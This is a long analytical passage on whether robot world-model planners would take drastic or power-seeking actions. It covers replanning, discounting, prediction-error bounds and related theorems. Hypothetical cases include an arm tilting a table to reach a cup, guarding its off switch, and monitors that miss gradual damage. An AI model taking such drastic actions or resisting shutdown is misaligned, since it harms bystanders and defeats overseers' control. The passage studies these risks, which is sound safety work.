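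To remove the delay, Bansal and colleagues trained the network with a new penalty, which measures the distance when the recorded agent reached the goal and adds a penalty for moving away afterwards. Frequent replanning then no longer lowered the network's success. Averaged over eleven sets of 50 trials, the new network succeeded in 94.5% of Push-T trials when it replanned after every block and in 87.5% when it carried out whole plans.

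### Why a moving deadline changes the plan

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that delays forever. At each step the agent can collect a single reward or wait. Collecting at once gives 1/2, after one step 2/3, after two steps 3/4, and so on. An agent that counts only the next two steps prefers to wait one step and then collect. One step later it faces the same kind of choice and waits again, so it never collects anything. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes a similar agent.

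Lattimore and Hutter call a way of weighting future rewards time-consistent if, in every environment, the agent never has a reason to change its plan merely because time has passed. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that the agent gives at time $k$ to a reward at time $t$. They prove that the weights are time-consistent if and only if, for every $k$, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

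The later weights must therefore be the original weights multiplied by a single number. A moving window of two steps fails this test because it gives step 3 a weight of 0 at step 1 and a weight of 1 at step 2, and 1 is not a multiple of 0. A terminal cost with a receding horizon also fails, because all its weight lies on a step that keeps moving. A fixed final date passes. Among weightings that depend only on the length of the delay, only geometric discounting, the fixed-factor kind described earlier, passes. Geometric discounting can still be short-sighted because, as Hutter points out, every effective horizon is too short for some task.

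The theorem guarantees only that at least one environment will cause trouble. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious cases seem rare in game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way. The arm's case is also milder than their example, because waiting is only as good as starting.

One simple change that would make the arm start is to shrink the horizon, so that the first plan covers 11 steps, the next ten, and so on. The arm can then waste at most one step before further delay would raise its cost. However, someone has to set the deadline in advance, and the planner looks less and less far ahead as the deadline approaches.

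A designer could instead add a small penalty for every step the arm spends away from the goal, such as 0.001 times the distance at each imagined step. With a horizon of 11, the distances add up to 72 if the arm goes for the stick at once and to 82 if it first waits a step. The total scores are 0.072 and 0.082, and the planner picks the lower one, so the arm starts at once. The direct route still scores just over 6, so the penalty is too small to change which route is better. A fixed penalty for every imagined step would not work, since all plans have the same number of steps.

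Procrastination would delay a drastic detour as it delays a harmless one, but it offers little protection. It also lowers success on ordinary tasks, so engineers have a strong reason to remove it.

A more far-reaching fix would be to have the planner predict its own replanning. It currently makes each plan as if the arm will carry it out to the end, when in fact it will replan before then. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) shows what happens when an investor corrects the same mistake. To predict tomorrow's decision, the investor has to look as far as tomorrow's horizon, which is one day beyond today's. The same holds for each day after that, so the horizon stretches into the distant future. A planner that modelled its own later decisions would likewise have to consider distant consequences, and would lose whatever protection its short horizon had given.

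### Committing to a plan

A planner can replan too rarely as well as too often. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that planning only once lowered success in every comparison that used the same search for each plan. However, replanning uses more computation, and whether replanning or one thorough search used it better depended on the task. On Push-T, one thorough search succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, while replanning with the same total amount of search succeeded in 52. In a maze, replanning succeeded in 89.6% of episodes, compared with 77.1% for a single search that used nearly five times as many samples.

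In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) studied the same choice in a two-level planner. They left LeWorldModel unchanged and added a higher level like the one in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*. The table shows success on Push-T for goals at three distances. Each figure is an average over three runs of 50 attempts, using the best settings they found.

| Planner | Goal 25 steps away | 50 steps | 75 steps |
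|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel alone | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Plain hierarchy | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Restricted search, frequent replanning | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Restricted search, committed plan | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

The plain hierarchy did worse than LeWorldModel alone at every distance. To find out why, Caselli and colleagues replaced its subgoals with real later scenes from the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%. The lower level could therefore follow good subgoals, and the poor results came mostly from the subgoals the higher level chose.

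They then measured how far the higher level's first and second predicted subgoals lay from the corresponding recorded scenes, as a mean squared error.

| Source of the macro-actions | First subgoal | Second subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings, each prediction starting from the true scene | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| Recordings, second prediction starting from the first | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by the search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

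With recorded macro-actions, the error grows from the first subgoal to the second, as expected. With macro-actions from the search, the error is about four times as large for the first subgoal but almost zero for the second. The second error is small because the search selects macro-actions whose final prediction lies close to the goal, not because the model predicts the second scene well. The search found macro-actions that meet this criterion in the model's predictions, but their first subgoal is one the agent can't use. This most affects a planner that replans frequently, because it pursues only the first subgoal of each plan before making a new one.

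The restricted search avoids many of these false plans by slightly varying macro-actions from the training recordings. Caselli and colleagues tried it with frequent replanning and with a committed planner, which chose its whole list of subgoals at the start and moved to the next after a fixed time. The committed planner's lower level still replanned on the way to each subgoal.

At 50 steps, commitment raised success from 48.7% to 64.0%, though those two planners also differ in how many macro-actions they look ahead. With otherwise identical settings, the gain was larger, from 34.7% to 64.0%. At 75 steps, commitment lowered success from 32.7% to 22.0%, probably because the later subgoals on the original list had become too inaccurate by the time the agent needed them. On a second task, moving a cube, commitment did not help at any distance.

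LeWorldModel alone shows a similar pattern. For goals 50 steps away, it succeeded in 36.0% of attempts when it replanned after every block of five steps and in 52.7% when it carried out all five blocks of its plan. Doubling its horizon to ten blocks reduced success to 22.0%, so a longer horizon doesn't help a planner that can't search or predict that far. The larger two-level planners described earlier did much better on Push-T. Caselli and colleagues limit their conclusion to hierarchies added to a small, fixed model.

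### Deliberate schemes and accumulated side effects

The experiments on replanning measured success but not damage, so we can only infer how replanning affects drastic action. The inferred effect differs between a scheme that the planner selects as a whole, such as tilting the table until the cup slides, and small harms that add up over many plans.

Frequent replanning makes planners with a weak search less likely to carry out a deliberate scheme. Suppose the planner finds the rare seven-step plan for tilting the table. Carrying out all seven steps before replanning would complete the scheme. But if the arm replans after the first step, a new search would find the remaining six in fewer than one decision in a hundred, so the arm will almost certainly go back to stretching towards the cup.

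This protection exists because the search is weak. A planner that starts each search from the rest of its previous plan would keep the scheme, and so would one that always finds the best plan. If predictions are exact and the deadline is fixed, the rest of the best plan is still best after the first step, so replanning changes nothing. Replanning can even help the scheme succeed. To slide a cup along a tilting table without dropping it, the arm would have to keep adjusting for the slope, much as the cart keeps moving to balance the pole.

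A planner that replans often also predicts accidents earlier. Suppose the arm pushes a cup that will slide off the table at step seven, and the planner's horizon is five steps, so the first plan does not include the fall. If the planner replans after every step, it predicts the fall at step two, with five steps left to catch the cup. If it replans only after the arm has carried out the whole plan, it predicts the fall at step five, with two steps left.

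Gradual damage is harder to prevent, because no single plan contains much of it. Suppose pressing on the edge of the table brings the cup slightly closer and lowers the edge by 4 millimetres per step. A five-step plan lowers the edge by 2 centimetres. After 50 steps it is 20 centimetres lower, whether the arm has replanned ten times or fifty. The damage depends on how long the arm is allowed to continue, and if the goal is infeasible, the arm never reaches a point where the task is done.

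A guardrail could miss this damage if it compared the scene at the end of each plan only with the scene at its start. A rule that allowed 2 centimetres of tilt per plan would accept every plan here, whereas the same limit measured from the start of the task would stop the arm at 2 centimetres. A monitor that ended the attempt once the distance to the goal stopped falling would also miss the damage, because the tilt keeps reducing that distance.

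## What the world model can and cannot predict

A robot arm's planner won't tilt a table to bring a cup within reach, even if that would work, unless its world model predicts that the cup will slide. Premise 2, that resources or control would bring the goal closer, therefore has to hold in the model's predictions as well as in the world. Premise 5 requires those predictions to be accurate enough for the plan to work.

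### What four-second clips contain

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2-AC's world model on four-second clips, each with 16 frames and the 15 actions between them. The model mostly trained by predicting the next embedding from the true embeddings before it. An additional loss term made it predict two steps ahead using its own output, but it never trained on longer chains of its own predictions.

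A four-second clip is rarely long enough to show both a payment and what it buys. If the arm handed someone a banknote and that person fetched the cup an hour later, no clip could show both events, so the model couldn't learn that one led to the other. People's reactions also often take too long to fit in a clip. Someone who hears a table tip over needs more than a few seconds to come in and deal with the robot.

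The encoder learned from videos of people. In a separate experiment, Assran and colleagues trained a small network on top of V-JEPA 2 to predict what a cook would do one second later. The correct action was among its top five predictions about 40% of the time, and accuracy was lower for actions further in the future. The embeddings therefore contain some information about human behaviour. But the world model learned the effects of the arm's actions from recordings of robot arms alone, so it had little or no chance to learn how people respond to those actions.

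The model also can't learn about shutdown from its training data. Assran and colleagues calculated each action from how far the gripper had moved between two frames, so every action in the data succeeded by definition. If someone had cut the power during a recording, the remaining actions would have been zeros, as if the operator had held the arm still. The model therefore can't learn that a switched-off arm doesn't respond to commands. Given a plan of 18 movements, it predicts the view after all 18, without accounting for the chance that someone switches the arm off after nine, so guarding the off switch can't improve a plan's score.

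These gaps come from the training data, and developers have good reasons to fill them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that the diversity of the training data limits how well a model can generalize, and that only the internet offers enough diversity. Internet video shows many tables tipping over and many people reacting. A model that learned the consequences of actions from such video could predict some of what V-JEPA 2-AC can't. The paper also warns that a fixed dataset may never include the most important events, such as safety-critical failures, so even a model trained on broad data could fail to predict the harm a plan would cause.

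### How errors grow

A model with the right training data still makes small errors, and these can grow when it uses each prediction as the input for the next. Let $E_t$ be the largest possible error after $t$ steps. Suppose that each step adds an error of at most $e$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, the amplification factor. Then

$$E_{t+1} \le L\,E_t + e$$

If the first embedding is exact, the error is at most $e$ after one step, $e(1 + L)$ after two and $e(1 + L + L^2)$ after three. Adding up the series for $h$ steps gives

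$$E_h \le e\,\frac{L^h - 1}{L - 1}$$

When $L$ is exactly 1, the sum is simply $he$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived a bound of this kind for learned models. For a one-step error of 0.02, the bound depends heavily on the amplification factor:

| Amplification factor $L$ | Bound after 5 steps | Bound after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
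| 1.1 | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.15 | 9.4 |

The planner ranks two plans correctly if the error in each plan's predicted distance is less than half the difference between their true distances. In the stick example, at a horizon of 7, fetching the stick ends 1 unit closer to the cup than reaching directly, and at horizons of 10 or more it ends 6 units closer. With $e = 0.02$ and $L = 1.2$, in the same units, the bound guarantees that the planner ranks fetching the stick above reaching directly at every horizon from 7 to 18.

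Halving the one-step error to 0.01 extends this guarantee only to 22 steps, while reducing the amplification factor to 1.1 instead extends it to 29. A model can therefore become much better at predicting the next frame without becoming much more reliable over long plans.

The bound describes the worst case, and real errors often grow more slowly. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studied models that predict changes in simulated networks of 50 connected nodes. Its version of the bound includes an error in the starting state, which also grows by a factor of $L$ at every step. Song and Cai estimated amplification factors between 8.7 and 224.9. With factors this large, the bound allows enormous errors after 32 steps. Yet the typical error hardly changed between 4 and 32 steps, and it was smallest for the network with the largest factor. However, some runs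 diverged in three of the seven kinds of network.

Measurements on JEPA models also show that errors grow with the number of steps. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) tracked the embedding error over 50 steps in four tasks and fitted a straight line to its growth. It reduced both the error and its growth rate by predicting each later state directly from the sequence of actions leading to it. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) decoded LeWorldModel's predictions for the two-room world into images. The images were accurate at first, but positions drifted and shapes became distorted as the predictions neared step 95.

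The actual error may never get as large as the bound of 9.4. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) measured errors on a scale where 1 is the average distance between the embeddings of two unrelated states. In both models it tested, the error levelled off near 1. On this scale, a bound above 1 no longer guarantees that the prediction contains any information about the actual scene. A planner that looked that far ahead would choose almost at random between tilting the table and leaving it alone.

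The bound by Cui and colleagues grows only in proportion to the horizon because it measures a different quantity, the loss in the probability of reaching the goal. It also grows with the square root of the training error, so engineers would have to cut that error to a quarter to double the horizon without loosening the bound.

### Predicting in longer jumps

Engineers can also reduce accumulated error by making fewer predictions. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Step*, note that neighbouring video frames are so alike that a model can predict the next one fairly well by nearly copying the current one. This teaches the model little about where a long sequence of actions leads.

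A modified version of LeWorldModel accepts one to five blocks of actions, each lasting five simulator steps, and predicts the final embedding directly. Its training began with single blocks and gradually added longer sequences. The original LeWorldModel needs five successive predictions to cover a plan of 25 simulator steps, but the modified version can cover it in one. With the earlier numbers, the error bound for five predictions at $L = 1.2$ is 0.15, so a single prediction gives a better guarantee if its error is below 0.15.

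The table shows success rates for goals taken from a recording 25 to 100 steps after the start.

| Task and model | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, LeWorldModel | 88% | 58% | 34% | 36% |
| Two rooms, variable-length model | 96% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| Moving a cube, LeWorldModel | 74% | 44% | 46% | 42% |
| Moving a cube, variable-length model | 74% | 54% | 54% | 50% |
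| Push-T, LeWorldModel | 90% | 46% | 12% | 8% |
| Push-T, variable-length model | 94% | 60% | 20% | 12% |

These figures somewhat overstate the new model's performance, because Du and colleagues report the best of five planner settings for each entry. The setting that reached 68% in the two-room world achieved only 4% on Push-T at the same distance, half of LeWorldModel's rate. The agent had only 50 steps in every test, so it may have run out of time on some of the farther goals.

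Du and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller accumulated errors. In their illustrated example, LeWorldModel's prediction stays in the first room while the true path goes through the door. But they trained the encoder together with the predictor, so their method also changed the embedding distances that the planner minimizes. In work by You and colleagues, changing only the cost improved LeWorldModel's success in the two-room world even more. Better prediction may explain only part of the improvement that Du and colleagues found.

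Progress was much smaller on Push-T, where the agent has to push an object precisely. Longer jumps reduce accumulated error, but they don't stop the number of possible plans from growing, which is the other obstacle Assran and colleagues name. They expect world models that can plan further ahead to solve many more complex tasks.

### Why success at long tasks requires an accurate model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned how its world works, even if it was trained to choose actions directly, because anyone could reconstruct a model of that world from its choices. Training such an agent without a separate world model therefore does not avoid the problem of prediction.

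Their agent receives goals made up of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is the goal's depth, $n$. The agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate reconstructed from the agent's choices. The theorem states that

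$$\lvert \hat P - P \rvert \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses the agent's choices between pairs of goals. Suppose an action sometimes opens a door, and the agent can aim for either at most 30 successes in 100 attempts or more than 30. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If we vary the threshold, we can estimate how often the action works from the number at which the agent switches goals.

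For an action that works half the time, an agent with no failures at depth 51 must have learned that probability to within 0.1. An agent that does only half as well as possible must have learned it just as accurately if its goals go to depth 101. Accuracy therefore increases with both the agent's success rate and the depth of the goals it can achieve.

The requirement is much weaker for rare events. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.001, the perfect agent's estimate at depth 51 could still be off by about 0.006, six times the true probability. So an agent can be very capable without having learned about an unlikely accident.

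Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next state needs no such model. Suppose one button opens a door and the other never does. The agent should press the first button whether it works 60% or 90% of the time, so its choice doesn't reveal the probability. Similarly, a machine that presses on a table to make a cup slide immediately only needs to have learned that pressing works better than the alternatives. Causing harm directly therefore requires much less knowledge than carrying out a scheme with many stages.

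The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent fully observes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observed worlds and to agents that choose at random. Neither paper shows that an agent uses its implicit model to plan.

V-JEPA 2-AC has an explicit world model, so the theorem isn't needed to show that one exists. The theorem matters for premise 5 because it covers machines of any design. A machine that can reliably complete many long tasks, including a scheme to acquire resources, must have learned a good deal about how the world responds. Poor world models therefore protect against competent schemes of this kind, but only until the models improve. Developers will keep trying to improve them because the same knowledge makes machines useful for long tasks.

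### Accurate in some places and wrong in others

No real agent succeeds equally well at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a less-than-optimal agent will fall below any fixed standard of success once goals become deep enough. For example, an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each sub-goal does only 37% as well as possible on a sequence of 100, and less than 1% as well on a sequence of 500. A guarantee that covers all goals therefore can't extend to unlimited depth.

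The test covers one transition at a time, meaning one action and one possible result. If the agent does well on goals designed to isolate that transition, its choices must reflect an accurate estimate of the probability of that result. In an example at depth 100, the new guarantee limits the error to 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier theorem. The test requires an independent measurement of the true probability, for example from a simulator, so it's hard to apply in an open environment.

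In a maze with 625 positions, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door where the agent had passed the test, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent took a nearly optimal route to fetch the key and open the door. When its goal was to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

They also show that an agent's failures alone aren't enough to determine what it has learned. For an agent that performs badly, we can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. The agent may have an inaccurate model, or it may be planning badly with a good one.

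A planner with such uneven knowledge can still take drastic action. To tilt the table successfully, it has to predict how the table responds to pressure and when the cup starts to slide, but it doesn't need to predict anything about money, people or its own shutdown. Premise 5 can therefore hold for one destructive plan long before it holds for power-seeking in general. The planner could also predict the cup's movement accurately but fail to account for a person whose foot is under the table.

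### Competent drastic action and blunders

If the arm tilts the table because its model wrongly predicts that this will bring the cup closer, that is a blunder. A blunder requires only a false prediction that happens to favour an extreme plan. Drastic action is competent when the prediction is right and the plan works. The classic argument is about competent action, because it depends on resources and control actually helping.

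The actions in V-JEPA 2-AC's training data are calculated from the gripper's recorded movement, so pressing on a solid table would appear as an action close to zero. The model therefore has no examples of a large downward command that the table blocks. It might predict that the gripper would pass through the table, and the planner would then rank the plan by an outcome that can't occur.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes how such an error can affect a robot's actions. When the training data contain too few examples of an action, the model can predict too good a result for it, so the planner ranks it first and the robot carries it out. As in the hierarchy that Caselli and colleagues tested, the search favours plans that look good only because of a prediction error.

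A larger search can make the problem worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the more an agent plans with a flawed model, the more it may exploit the model's errors. If all plans are equally good and their prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, the most favourable error averages about 1.5 standard deviations among ten plans and about 3.8 among 8,000.

Infeasible goals probably also make blunders more likely. Suppose a strange plan would actually end at a distance of 12 from the goal. If the cup is within reach, an ordinary plan might end at 0.5, so the strange plan would rank first only if the model underestimated its distance by more than 11.5. If the cup is out of reach and the best ordinary plan ends at 6, an underestimate of more than 6 is enough.

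Engineers can train several models and treat disagreement between their predictions as a warning that a plan goes beyond the training data. A planner that avoided such plans would make fewer blunders. However, Wang and colleagues cite cases in which uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to harm performance. And if tilting the table works, better data would bring the models' predictions about it into agreement, so this safeguard wouldn't stop drastic actions that are effective.

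Better models should therefore reduce blunders while making competent drastic action more likely. If the robot saved its predictions, investigators could tell the two apart after an accident by comparing the predicted view with the camera's recording. Wang and colleagues found that studies of real systems often lack such intermediate records. If the cup slid as predicted, the planner would probably choose the same plan again even with a more accurate model.
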